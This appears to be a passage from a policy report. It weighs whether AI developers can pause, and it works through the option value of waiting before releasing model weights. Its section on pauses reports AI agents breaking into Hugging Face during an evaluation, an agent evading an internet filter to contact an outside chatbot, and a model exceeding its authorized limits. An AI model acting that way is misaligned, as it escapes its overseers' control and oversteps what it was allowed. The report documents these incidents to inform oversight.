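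They then followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for language, time and other differences. Each update was associated with lower variety on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one. On the two significant measures, the drop was small, about a seventh of the standard deviation left in users' scores after the controls.

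The study doesn't establish that the models caused the drop, since something else could have changed at the same time as an update. Less varied messages also don't show that users' beliefs had changed, let alone that the beliefs were false or hard to correct. A user who finds a new model good at one task may ask for that task more often. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and recommend randomized trials, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

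### Whether developers can still stop

OpenAI twice halted work on its most advanced models in 2026. In July its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

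On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and their use with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

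These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop quickly, even with a lot of money at stake. OpenAI acted without a regulator's order and without a replacement for what it paused. But it could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because it had not published the weights, as the developer of an open-weight model does.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that the whole industry could stop. OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and the first pause ended with a more capable release. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved its own model. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside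 auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The pauses also did little to reduce dependence on AI. Holding back a new model is like cancelling a planned power plant, as E.On did at Kingsnorth. It prevents further commitments but does not make existing users less dependent.

### What waiting is worth

A pause is most valuable just before a step that nobody can reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. If people will learn more later, an irreversible choice today has an extra disadvantage, because it removes the chance to act on what they learn. This holds even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

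Suppose a developer has to decide whether to publish a model's parameters. Publishing is worth $10 million to society in the first year. In the second year, it brings a benefit of $40 million if the model is safe or a loss of $30 million if it is harmful. Each is equally likely, and the developer will know which by the end of the first year.

| Choice | First year | Second year if safe | Second year if harmful | Expected total |
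|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $10 million | $40 million | −$30 million | $15 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | $40 million | 0 | $20 million |
| Offer the model as a service and withdraw it if harmful | $10 million | $40 million | 0 | $30 million |

Publishing now is worth $15 million, but waiting is worth $20 million because the developer can avoid the harmful case. Without new information, publishing in the second year would be worth an expected $5 million, so the chance to learn adds $15 million. Economists call this added value the option value of waiting, and publishing now makes sense only if the first year's benefit exceeds it.

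Offering the model as a service has the highest expected total because the developer gets the first year's benefit and can still withdraw it. This assumes a service is as useful as a published model. If the service provided only half the benefit, because some users need their own copy, its expected total would be $15 million, the same as for publishing now.

Waiting is less useful if people learn nothing in the meantime. Collingridge's dilemma suggests this is a danger, since some harms appear only after wide use. Developers can partly avoid this problem by offering a service they can withdraw, provided users do not become so dependent on it that withdrawing it would do more harm than keeping it.

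A government that delays closing a coal plant might save money if wind power gets cheaper or climate damage turns out smaller than expected. But each year of delay adds CO2 to the atmosphere that closing the plant later won't remove.
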